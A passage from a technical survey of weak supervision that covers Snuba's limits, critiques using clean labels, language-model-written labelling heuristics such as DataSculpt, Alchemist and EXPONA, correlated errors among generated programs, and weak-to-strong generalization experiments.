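The benchmark includes some tests of what limited Snuba's performance. On the handwritten digits, a random search over mixtures of nine measures for choosing heuristics and thresholds found nothing appreciably better than F1, which had seemed a likely problem because it rarely favours abstaining. Letting each heuristic use up to four primitives helped, but going beyond four added little.

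Adding a person back into Interactive Weak Supervision had mixed effects. Accuracy rose from 80 to 98 percent on fluid turbulence but fell from 60 to 57 percent on Yelp, where coverage also fell from 100 to 54 percent. The person saw only each rule's scores on the 100 labels, so they had little chance to apply outside knowledge.

### Why CLIP's scores can lower coverage

With principal components as primitives, Snuba labelled 96 percent of the warped digits, 97 percent of the scrambled digits and all of the IMDb reviews. With CLIP's scores instead, it labelled 15, 13 and 27 percent, respectively. It labelled about 72 percent of the photographs with either set of primitives.

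The benchmark did not isolate the cause, but two are likely. CLIP gives a clear photo of a dog a high score for "dog", high enough for a heuristic based on that score to vote. A digit warped onto a sphere resembles little in CLIP's training data, so the ten scores CLIP gives it are probably a poor guide to which digit it is, and few such images pass the threshold.

The other likely cause is that CLIP supplies only one score per class, which gives Snuba ten primitives for digits and two for reviews, compared with 100 principal components. With so few primitives, Snuba has few ways to build another heuristic for the examples that the first ones skipped.

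Lower coverage is acceptable if accuracy rises enough. On the warped digits, Snuba's accuracy rose from 15 to 31 percent, but the number of correct labels per 100 images fell from 15 to 5. On the IMDb reviews, its coverage fell by nearly three quarters, while its accuracy rose only from 56 to 57 percent.

### The 2023 critique: just train on the clean labels

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) criticised weak supervision more broadly in *Weaker Than You Think*. They used eight English text datasets from WRENCH, a 2021 benchmark that supplies heuristics so researchers can compare ways of learning from them. People wrote most of these heuristics, typically as keyword searches or simple text patterns.

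Methods for learning from such heuristics are meant to work without clean (trusted) labels, but researchers had used hundreds or thousands of them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, directly on those clean labels, and it beat these methods in almost every case. Without clean labels, the methods barely improved on the heuristics' own labels.

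They then reduced the number of clean labels. On most of the classification tasks, direct fine-tuning overtook one of the best weakly supervised methods at 10 to 20 labels per class. That is 20 to 40 labels in total for a two-class task and 100 to 200 for a ten-class task.

But a user with some clean labels and some heuristics can train on both. The simplest way is to fine-tune a model on the heuristics' labels and then on the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues found that this did about as well as much more elaborate methods. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *Stronger Than You Think*. The table shows accuracies from the 2025 runs, in percent, with 5 and 50 clean labels per class.

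| Task | Clean labels in total | Trained on clean labels | Trained on heuristics' labels | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Types of question (TREC) | 30 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 300 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 50 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 |
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 500 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 10 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 |
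| Yelp reviews | 100 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |

Adding the heuristics improved accuracy by 15 to 21 points with five labels per class, but by 3 points at most with 50. The critique is therefore right for users who have 50 labels per class but overstated for those who have five. The results also support WISDOM's first criticism, that Snuba wastes the seed labels by not training the end model on them.

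Clean labels that contradicted the heuristics were the most useful. Results got much worse when more than 70 percent of the clean labels matched the heuristics' labels. Snuba returns only to the seed examples on which its heuristics have low confidence, so it doesn't search for these contradictions.

### The 2025 reply: harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues replied that the WRENCH tasks are too easy. Most have few classes and need no special knowledge. Their benchmark, BOXWRENCH, has harder text tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types or finding unfair clauses in terms of service. People again wrote the heuristics, but more carefully, and a law graduate student wrote those for the unfair clauses.

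For each task, they looked for the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with training on clean and heuristic labels together. The number was below 200 on four of six older tasks, but above 1,000 on the bank queries and on a task with product reviews. On the unfair clauses, training on clean labels alone was still far behind with all 200 available labels. When Zhang and colleagues improved the heuristics for ChemProt, the number rose from about 800 to about 1,600, measured by F1.

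The catch-up point alone can exaggerate the benefit, so this table shows how far ahead training on both was. The figures are points of accuracy, or of F1 for the unfair clauses, with the number of clean labels in brackets.

| Task | Classes | Lead with an eighth of the clean labels | Lead with all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank queries | 77 | 28.9 (125) | 1.6 (1,000) |
| Product reviews | 31 | 1.0 (726) | 0.2 (5,805) |
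| Requests to a voice assistant | 18 | 2.5 (254) | 0.1 (2,033) |
| ChemProt, revised heuristics | 10 | 10.0 (200) | 0.4 (1,607) |
| Unfair clauses | 9 | 5.2 (25) | 23.5 (200) |

On the product reviews, direct training hadn't quite caught up after 5,805 labels, but it was only one point behind at 726.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels for 77 types of bank query is about 13 per type, which is within the range of 10 to 20 that Zhu and colleagues found. The unfair clauses fit as well, because more than 90 percent of the sentences belong to one class, so 200 labels probably include no more than about 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. BOXWRENCH mainly adds evidence that getting 10 labels per class can require labelling many examples when there are many classes or some are rare.

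The comparison also leaves out the labelled examples that people studied before writing the heuristics, 250 of them for most of the tasks. On the bank queries, the heuristics plus 250 clean labels gave 75.2 percent accuracy, as did direct training on 500 labels, the same total once the studied examples are counted. On ChemProt, the heuristics plus 200 clean labels gave 68.5 percent, and direct training on 401 gave 68.4. The heuristics did better on the unfair clauses. They took only 24 labelled examples to write, and with 100 more clean labels they led to an F1 of 48.3, compared with 34.7 for direct training on 200.

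Heuristics save more labelling effort when people can reuse them. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English and applied the English heuristics unchanged. Training directly in each language took more than 1,000 labels to match the results.

### When generating heuristics pays

When more labels can be bought, the catch-up point shows roughly how many a user needs before dropping the heuristics. When people can't label the task, more labels can't be bought, so the relevant comparison is between different uses of the same few seed labels. AutoWS-Bench-101 made that comparison, and direct training did better on seven of ten datasets. It therefore makes sense to start by training a simple classifier on a pretrained model's features, and to keep generated heuristics only if adding them improves on that classifier.

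Generated heuristics are most likely to help when there are only a few seeds per class and many unlabelled examples. Five seeds per class were enough in the experiments that combined clean labels with human-written heuristics. But a generator also has to find its rules in the seeds, and ten labels were too few for Snuba.

The primitives also have to be informative. When they are, Snuba can do very well. On the Basketball dataset, *AutoWS-Bench-101* reports an F1 of 62.6 with Snuba's heuristics, 43.2 with hand-written ones and 65.0 with true labels for all the data. In the main comparison, Snuba's accuracy was lowest, at 8 percent, on the warped digits with only raw pixels as primitives.

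A pretrained model can supply good primitives, but if it can already do the task, one can just ask it for the labels. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. It did well on the product reviews, where heuristics added least, and poorly on ChemProt and the unfair clauses, where they added much more. Newer models are far more capable, so fewer tasks will now be like those last two. Generated heuristics are most promising for tasks where the pretrained model's features contain the answer but the model can't give it directly. The malware dataset is an example, if only by a narrow margin. ResNet-18 was trained on photographs and has no category for malware, yet heuristics built on its outputs were right 76 percent of the time.

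## Language models write the heuristics, 2022 to 2026

Snuba could learn that "subscribe to my channel" is a typical spam phrase only from its seed examples. A language model trained on much of the web can suggest that phrase without seeing any labelled comments. Since 2022, researchers have used this knowledge in two ways. Some ask the model questions about every example and treat each answer as a vote on the label. Others have the model write small labelling programs, which run on the whole dataset with no further calls to the model.

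### Questions as heuristics

In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) turned labelling rules into yes-or-no questions for a language model. To find spam under YouTube videos, for example, they asked the model whether a comment tells the reader to do something. A yes is a vote for spam and a no is an abstention, since plenty of spam makes no request. A label model then merges the votes as usual.

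Asking a language model a question can catch wordings that a text search misses. A search for variants of "check out" found 45 percent of the spam, and every comment it flagged was spam. When asked whether a comment contained those words, the open language model T0++ found 58 percent of the spam, but only 76 percent of the comments it flagged were spam. It also answered yes to comments that had a similar meaning but didn't contain the words.

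Smith and colleagues turned human-written rules for three datasets from the WRENCH benchmark into questions, and compared these with a single direct question such as "is this spam?" T0++ answered the questions, and the table shows the scores of end models trained on the resulting labels.

| Task | One direct question | Many questions, merged | People's original rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
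| Text-message spam (F1) | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Married couples in the news (F1) | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

The gains depended on the model. With three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using many questions lowered the score in four of nine comparisons. Much of the outside knowledge still came from the people who wrote the rules behind the questions.

The method is expensive because it runs the model once for each rule on each example. The text-message task has 73 rules and 4,571 training messages, so it needs more than 330,000 calls. Smith and colleagues left out the largest GPT-3 model because of the cost.

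### Programs written once

A language model can write a labelling program in one call, and the program takes almost no compute to run. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, first presented in 2023, that used OpenAI's Codex model to write the heuristics. The prompt describes the task and specifies what the program should return for each class and for cases it can't decide.

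Codex did not always follow the last instruction. One of its programs labels a comment spam if it contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and not spam otherwise, so it never abstains. On the text messages, the average human-written rule covered 0.7 percent of messages and was 97 percent accurate. With the basic prompt, the average Codex program covered 82 percent and was 90 percent accurate. That accuracy is not much higher than the 87 percent achieved by labelling every message "not spam", since only 13 percent of the messages are spam.

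Huang and colleagues also applied the programs only to examples that human-written rules had left unlabelled. This raised coverage to 100 percent on all six datasets. With the basic prompt, the end models' average scores across five label models rose by 0.9 to 4.0 points on three datasets and fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points on the other three.

*Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (Guan, Chen and Koudas, 2023) describes DataSculpt, a system that shows a language model 50 unlabelled examples, one at a time, and asks for each example's class and the keywords or text patterns that indicate it. Each keyword becomes a heuristic that votes for that class when the keyword appears and otherwise abstains. A heuristic can be good even if the model mislabels the example it came from. For instance, the model might label a review that says "will never come again" as positive and give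 "come again" as the keyword, which is still a reasonable sign of a positive review.

DataSculpt then removes heuristics that nearly duplicate an existing one or are less than 60 percent accurate on a labelled validation set. A heuristic that never votes on the validation set passes the accuracy filter automatically. On the text messages, the average keyword heuristic covered 0.7 percent of examples, so a validation set of 100 messages would not contain a keyword that rare about half the time. The validation sets in these experiments had between 120 and 12,000 labels, so this probably happened less often.

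With GPT-3.5 and the basic prompt, DataSculpt's end models beat those trained on human-written rules on four of the ten datasets that had such rules: YouTube spam, IMDb, Yelp and married couples. They did much worse on specialised tasks. On CDR, which involves finding chemicals that cause diseases, F1 was 16, compared with 55 for human-written rules. GPT-4 with a more elaborate prompt reached 34. Snuba had also done worse than human-written rules on CDR, and a language model that knows little biomedicine can't close that gap. Current models know far more than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

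In *An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots*, Alor, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) extract rules from labelled queries without a language model, because they consider the results easier to inspect and cheaper to produce. The concern about inspection applies more to answers obtained by prompting a model than to programs the model writes, since anyone who knows Python can read the programs.

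### What Alchemist saves

*The ALCHEmist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from programs written by a language model with labels from the model itself. Its system, Alchemist, had GPT-3.5 write ten programs per dataset, using no labelled examples, and merged their votes with Snorkel. For comparison, GPT-3.5 labelled every training example itself. The scores are for end models trained on each set of labels, measured by F1 for the text messages and by accuracy for the other datasets.

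| Dataset | Cost of direct labels | Score with direct labels | Cost of programs | Score with programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube spam | $0.096 | 87.1 | $0.004 | 89.1 |
| Text-message spam | $0.240 | 90.7 | $0.004 | 90.0 |
| Yelp reviews | $3.873 | 84.5 | $0.005 | 57.5 |
| IMDb reviews | $3.400 | 73.7 | $0.004 | 66.2 |
| Medical abstracts | $1.944 | 31.1 | $0.006 | 34.6 |
| Cancer papers | $15.925 | 71.6 | $0.003 | 96.8 |
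| Financial comments | $0.201 | 64.1 | $0.007 | 66.0 |
| French book reviews | $0.641 | 61.1 | $0.006 | 69.0 |

The programs cost $0.04, compared with about $26 in total for direct labels. With GPT-4, directly labelling the 7,569 cancer papers would have cost over $1,200, while ten programs cost $0.70.

The abstract reports an average accuracy improvement of 12.9 percent, but this is the mean relative gain on only the five datasets where the programs did better. Including the three where they did worse lowers the mean to 2.7 percent. The cancer papers alone account for more than half of the gain on those five datasets.

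Using a better model to write the programs can recover some of the losses. On Yelp, programs written by GPT-4 led to 82 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for those written by GPT-3.5. But keyword programs have limits that a better model can't remove, because many reviews express displeasure without using any word on a list.

For images, Alchemist also has the language model choose the primitives, a job that Snuba left to people. When GPT-4o was asked for a program that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, it wrote one that compares the amounts of green and blue in the picture, which identifies the background instead of the bird. So Huang and colleagues had the model first name useful features, such as the type of foot, then used CLIP to score each photograph for those features and ran the programs on the scores. With GPT-4o and the larger of two CLIP models,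 accuracy was 47 percent on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, compared with 34 percent when CLIP classified the photographs directly. However, average accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 90 percent for CLIP.

### EXPONA: programs and classifiers together

Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, combine programs by a language model with small classifiers fitted to a seed set, as in Snuba. Their system, EXPONA, produces up to 20 heuristics of each of three types:

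- Surface heuristics are programs that GPT-4.1 writes from a task description and the class names, mostly keyword searches.
- Structural heuristics are classifiers that use word counts, with less weight on words that appear in many documents.
- Semantic heuristics are small neural networks that use text embeddings from BERT.

EXPONA fits each classifier to a random part of the seed set and gives it a confidence threshold, below which it abstains. To choose the threshold, it maximises a weighted harmonic mean of accuracy (which the paper calls precision) and coverage:

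score = (1 + b²) × accuracy × coverage / (b² × accuracy + coverage)

The weight b is 0.1 in the main experiments. A small b favours accuracy, and adding a fourth option to the three in the Snuba example with 100 seed examples shows how strongly. The fourth option is a very strict threshold at which the heuristic labels only ten examples, all correctly.

| Labelled | Correct | Accuracy | Snuba's F1 | Score with b = 0.1 | Score with b = 0.3 |
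| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.766 |
| 85 | 72 | 85% | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 70 | 63 | 90% | 0.741 | 0.897 | 0.879 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.182 | 0.918 | 0.574 |

Selecting by plain F1 gives 85 labels. Selecting by EXPONA's score with b at 0.3 gives 70, a choice that someone who wanted reliable labels might make. With b at 0.1, the result is ten labels. At that setting, a small percentage rise in accuracy counts about 78 times as much as the same percentage rise in coverage when coverage is 70 percent, and ten times as much when coverage is 10 percent. The two count equally only when coverage falls to about 1 percent.

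Ten correct labels out of ten is weak evidence of perfect accuracy. A heuristic that is right 80 percent of the time would label all ten correctly about 11 percent of the time, and EXPONA tries many classifiers and thresholds, which makes a perfect score by chance more likely. It also measures accuracy on seed examples that it may have used to fit the classifier. Lam and colleagues varied b on Massive, a set of requests to a voice assistant, and found that results improved as b rose to about 0.3 and then declined.

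After setting the thresholds, EXPONA discards any heuristic whose seed accuracy is below 90 percent of the best in its type. A second filter applies half of the strictest of these cutoffs across all types. On a two-class task, this filter removes nothing unless the best heuristic of some type does worse than chance.

### How much of EXPONA's gain comes from the language model

Lam and colleagues tested EXPONA on eleven text datasets, with seed sets of 18 to 1,800 examples. Its heuristics covered 98.9 percent of examples on average, compared with 95.1 percent for Alchemist and 78.6 percent for DataSculpt. Snuba averaged 69 percent, but they ran it on only five of the datasets. Coverage can be nearly complete despite strict thresholds because each set contains dozens of heuristics, and at least one of them usually labels a given example.

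The paper reports relative F1 gains of 3 to 46 percent for its end models over those of other methods. A small neural network trained only on the seed set is a more demanding baseline. Averaged over the eleven datasets, EXPONA's end models had an F1 of 77, compared with 73 for the seed-only network, 70 for Alchemist's end models and 62 for DataSculpt's. EXPONA matched the seed-only network on one dataset and beat it on the other ten, but the median lead was only 2.2 points. The largest leads were 15.7 points on YouTube spam, which had 18 seed labels, and 11.3 on financial comments, which had 87.

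EXPONA does better than most earlier generators in this same-label test, and its advantage is greatest where labels are scarce. Alchemist's result is better than it looks, because its basic prompt uses no labels. EXPONA's end models trained only on generated labels. Adding the seed labels might have improved them further, as it did in the earlier experiments with human-written heuristics.

The ablations suggest that GPT-4.1 contributed less than one might expect. The table shows the end models' F1 with each type of heuristic used alone.

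| Dataset | Surface | Structural | Semantic | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb reviews | 73.9 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Financial comments | 57.6 | 51.4 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Massive | 55.5 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 59.8 |

On IMDb and Massive, classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as the full system. The programs helped most on the financial comments. Bad programs can hurt performance. When a small open model, Gemma3-4B, wrote the programs, the full system's F1 on IMDb fell to 71.7, below that of the word-count classifiers alone.

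Letting the classifiers abstain raised F1 by 8.8 points on YouTube spam, 3.1 on news topics and 2.1 on the financial comments. All three datasets had full coverage with or without abstention, so the gains came from better labels on the same examples.

### Programs from one author share mistakes

Ten programs written by the same language model may use different word lists and still fail on the same comments. Label models then overestimate the programs' accuracy because they count the shared errors as evidence of it.

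Suppose three programs all mislabel the same 10 percent of comments, and each errs independently on 11 percent of the rest. Each program is right 80 percent of the time. Any two agree on 82 percent of comments, so the simple agreement formula gives an estimated accuracy of 90 percent for each program. When all three agree, the label model gives their label a 99.9 percent probability of being correct, but only 86 percent of those labels are right.

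Smith and colleagues measured how often pairs of questions led to the same wrong label. The errors overlapped heavily when Babbage, a GPT-3 model, answered the questions, and less when T0++ did. The clearest evidence about shared errors in programs comes from ordinary software, where engineers have long considered running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the average chance of a fully correct solution from 88 to 91 percent. That gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the versions, the share was below 30 percent. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than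 changing the model.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had implemented the same missile-defence specification. They ran 48 programs written by coding agents on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three. The human programmers' failures had also been correlated, so rules written by people can have the same problem.

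Labelling heuristics are wrong far more often than these programs, so the percentages may not carry over. But Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a labelling prompt can easily have these too. If the prompt doesn't say whether a musician's link to their own song is spam, a model has to guess each time it writes a program, and it will probably make the same guess each time.

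Using several models to write the heuristics should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong. They agree more if they share a developer or an architecture, and the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. Replacing weaker models with stronger ones may therefore improve each program but make the votes less independent. EXPONA's mix of programs and fitted classifiers probably provides more variety, although its two types of classifier share a seed set.

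EXPONA's results also give some indirect evidence that the heuristics' errors are correlated. FlyingSquid, a label model that assumes independent errors, led to an F1 of 49.0 on Massive, compared with 60.7 for Snorkel and 61.8 for a plain majority vote. Correlated errors can't fully explain FlyingSquid's low score, because Dawid and Skene's method also assumes independence and reached 60.9.

### Benchmarks the author may have seen

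Most of these experiments use public datasets that are older than the models. Smith and colleagues left out IMDb, Yelp, AG News and TREC because T0++'s developers had trained it on them. Later studies used some or all of these datasets with commercial models whose training data outsiders can't check.

Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its labelling accuracy on text-message spam and news topics, and Guan and colleagues suspected that it had memorised the official labels. Both tasks have blurry class boundaries, so a model that remembers the labels could do better than one that reasons. This is only a hypothesis, and step-by-step reasoning may have lowered accuracy for other reasons.

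Memorising a dataset would probably help a model label it directly more than it would help the model write labelling programs. A short program cannot hold thousands of remembered labels, though the model could still pick keywords that happen to work on that dataset. Comparisons with direct labelling may therefore understate the value of programs, while comparisons with human-written rules may overstate it. A fair test would use examples written after the model's training cutoff.

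### Quotas in place of a stopping rule

Snuba stops when a heuristic's seed accuracy and its estimated accuracy differ too much. Most of the newer systems stop at a fixed count. Alchemist prompts for ten programs, DataSculpt shows the model 50 examples, and EXPONA repeats its loop until each type has a set number of heuristics that pass the filters. If the filter accepts only heuristics that match the best in their type, the loop may never reach that number, and Lam and colleagues had to force such a run to stop.

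A quota does not show when adding more heuristics starts to make the labels worse. On the Massive dataset, raising EXPONA's quota from 20 to 40 heuristics per type increased coverage to 99.7 percent but made the labels less accurate. Lam and colleagues recommend adding heuristics until coverage stabilises. Coverage can be measured without true labels, but it can keep rising while accuracy falls.

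None of these stopping methods has a guarantee like Snuba's, but a guarantee is in one respect easier to get for programs written by a language model. Snuba's bound fails as stated because Snuba fits and scores its heuristics on the same seed examples. EXPONA's surface prompt contains only a task description and class names, so the seed labels can give an unbiased estimate of each resulting program's accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, as long as the count of programs includes the rejected ones and later rounds use no feedback from the seed labels.

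If 20 such programs label every example and there are 375 seed examples, as on IMDb, their accuracies on the seed examples are all within 0.09 of their true accuracies with 95 percent probability. With 18 seed examples, as on YouTube spam, the margin is 0.43. The bound would also fail if the author model had memorised the seed examples during training, and it does not cover EXPONA's fitted classifiers, which reuse the seed set.

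## Supervising models beyond human ability, 2023 to 2026

A superhuman model may be better at its task than any available teacher. Researchers study an analogous problem by training a large language model on labels from a much smaller one.

### Small models teach large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using GPT-4-family models whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

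1. Train a small model on half of the data, with true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train a student built on a much better vision model. AlexNet was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent, and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42 percent. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

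The main experiments covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language datasets | above 20% even across wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | going through models of intermediate size |
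| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | first training on the text of the responses, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students almost always beat their supervisors, even though training rewarded them only for agreeing with those supervisors. But the results were worst in reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train assistants from human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers improve it. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) also found that PGR declined steadily as the supervisor fell further behind the student's ceiling.

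The confidence method replaces each training label with a mixture:

target = (1 − w) × supervisor's label + w × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, w rises to 0.75 early in training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. However, the method rounds predictions so that half of each batch counts as positive, which suits the balanced classes the researchers used. Similar losses worked poorly on very unbalanced data, and the class balance may be unknown for a task nobody can label.

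Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily reproduce human mistakes. The GPT-4 models had no comparable practice at predicting smaller models. Second, the GPT-4 models had probably seen similar tasks in their training data, whereas nobody will have written down the answers to superhuman tasks. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this second concern, because its student had seen no image labels during pretraining.

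### Correcting labels and filling gaps

Burns and colleagues' supervisors labelled every example, while heuristics abstain on many. Lang and colleagues' theory covers both cases. Their review experiment with "incredible" and "horrible" showed two separate effects: pseudolabel correction, where the student is right on examples the teacher labelled wrongly, and coverage expansion, where the student is right on examples on which the teacher abstained.

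Both effects depend on neighbours, such as paraphrases of a review or slightly different views of a tumour. The heuristics label some truly aggressive tumours correctly, label others wrongly, and abstain on the rest. One of these three groups expands to another, with constants c and q, if every subset containing a share u of the first group, with u above q, has neighbours that make up more than c × u of the other. The theorems require this only for subsets that a possible student's right or wrong answers could define. They also require the student to give most examples the same label as their neighbours.

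The correction bound follows from some simple accounting. Let e be the share of labelled tumours that the heuristics get wrong. Suppose the student is right on a share u of the correctly labelled tumours and a share r of the mislabelled ones. Its true error, and its disagreement d with the heuristics, are

error = (1 − e)(1 − u) + e(1 − r)

d = (1 − e)(1 − u) + er

Subtracting one from the other gives error = d + e(1 − 2r). If the correctly labelled group expands to the mislabelled group, and the student always treats neighbours alike, then r is at least cu. The theorem's conditions also guarantee that u is at least 3/4. So

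error ≤ d + e(1 − 3c/2)

This is the bound given earlier, minus its term for neighbours that the student treats differently.

Suppose the heuristics label 1,000 aggressive tumours and wrongly call 200 of them harmless, so e is 0.2, and suppose c is 0.8. A student that is right on 760 of the 800 correctly labelled tumours must also be right on at least 76 percent (0.8 × 760/800) of the mislabelled ones, which is 152 tumours. If it is right on exactly 152, its error is 8.8 percent, compared with the heuristics' 20 percent. Without true labels, a user would see only that the student disagrees with the heuristics on 19.2 percent of the tumours. The theorem then bounds the student's error at 15.2 percent, which is looser but still below the heuristics' error.

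For coverage expansion, let t be the student's error on the tumours where the heuristics abstained. The ones it gets wrong have neighbours among the correctly labelled tumours, and it must be wrong on those too. The ones it gets right have neighbours among the mislabelled tumours, and it must be right on those. Both kinds of neighbour add to its disagreement with the heuristics, so

d ≥ (1 − e)ct + ec(1 − t)

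which rearranges to

t ≤ (d − ce) / (c(1 − 2e))

The theorem uses the larger of this value and q, and again includes a term for inconsistent treatment of neighbours. If c is again 0.8 and q is small, the bound is 6.7 percent. If c is only 0.3, because most of the unlabelled tumours look unlike the labelled ones, the bound rises to 73 percent, which is higher than the error rate from guessing.

Earlier theory accounted for neither effect. When both classes have equal coverage and an e of 0.2, a guarantee for the FlyingSquid label model would still hold if the student were wrong on 64 percent of the labelled examples and on every example left unlabelled. The new theory includes Blum and Mitchell's co-training as the special case where c is 1 and q is 0.

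The coverage bounds were less informative than the correction bounds in the review experiment. For reviews where the rule abstained, they were 37 percent for negative reviews and 33 percent for positive ones. Both bounds held, but they ranked the two classes in the wrong order, since the students did better on the negative reviews. Measuring c also requires true labels to identify which examples the teacher got wrong. On a task nobody can label, a user could compute d but would have to assume a value for c.

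Burns and colleagues also tried making their supervisors abstain, by keeping only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor was right about 60 percent of the time, but not when it was right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

### Examples that are both easy and hard

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) gives a more concrete account of where the useful neighbours come from. It divides features into easy ones, which the teacher can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. The most important examples contain both kinds of feature.

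Suppose the heuristics use only area, and that of 1,000 aggressive tumours, 500 are large without a telltale texture, 300 are large with it, and 200 are small with it. The heuristics label the large tumours well, so a network can learn from the 300 with both features that the texture is a sign of aggression, and then recognise the 200 small ones. Its sample for learning about texture is 300 images, not 1,000. If no large tumour had the texture, collecting more images of the same kinds wouldn't help the network recognise the small ones.

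Shin and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 examples that had only the easy feature and 100 that had only the hard feature, then gradually added examples with both. Most of the student's improvement over its teacher came on the hard-only examples. When few examples had both features, the student did worse than its teacher even on the easy-only examples, because it learned from the teacher's bad labels for the hard-only ones. A heuristic that abstained on the hard-only examples would leave those bad labels out.

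Real data doesn't come marked with which examples have both features, so they estimated it. They counted an example as hard-only if the teacher had low confidence in its label. Among the rest, they counted those whose embeddings were most similar to that of a hard-only example as having both. They tested this on 19 language datasets, with a model of half a billion parameters teaching one of 8 billion, and on nine datasets from WRENCH, with Snorkel's label model teaching a small neural network.

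The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of examples that had both features, and in the best cases it approached that of a student trained on true labels. In other cases the student did worse than its teacher, which Shin and colleagues attribute to too few examples with both features or too many errors in finding them. Where these examples were scarce, raising their share also meant using a smaller training set, so the experiments mix the effects of share and training set size.

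Their method of finding these examples needs no true labels for the new data, so it could help decide which unlabelled data to collect. When one source contained 90 percent such examples and another contained 10 percent, an algorithm that learned to favour the richer source beat random sampling on the datasets they highlight. They don't expect it to work when the examples are rare or hard to detect.

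### From easy cases to hard ones

When experts can label only the easy cases, the seed set contains no direct evidence about the hard ones. Suppose 40 percent of cases are easy, and a heuristic that never abstains is right on 95 percent of them. Its accuracy on all cases could be anywhere from 38 to 98 percent, depending on how it does on the other 60 percent. More easy seeds would make the 95 percent estimate more precise without narrowing that range. Any guarantee for the hard cases has to rest on something outside the seed set, such as an assumption that hard cases have enough easy neighbours.

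Experiments on whether models generalise from easy to hard cases give mixed results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used seven measures of difficulty, six of them based on human judgements such as school grade level. Models trained on easy examples often did as well on hard examples as models trained on hard ones. Since labels for hard examples are noisier and cost more, Hase and colleagues argue that collecting easy examples can be the better choice.

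*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar result for mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The researchers trained an evaluator on levels 1 to 3 and used it to guide a second model on harder problems. This method could outperform training directly on problems and answers from all five levels.

Burns and colleagues had less encouraging results with chess. They trained models on puzzles with difficulty ratings below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. This fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that gains shrink as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widens, even when the training questions are the harder ones.

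The form of the task may matter as much as its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on planning problems whose graphs had at most 14 nodes and edges in total. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on larger problems of the same form. The benefit was often close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in another representation. Hard cases that nobody can label may differ from easy ones in both size and representation.

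### Labels from the model's own sense of the task

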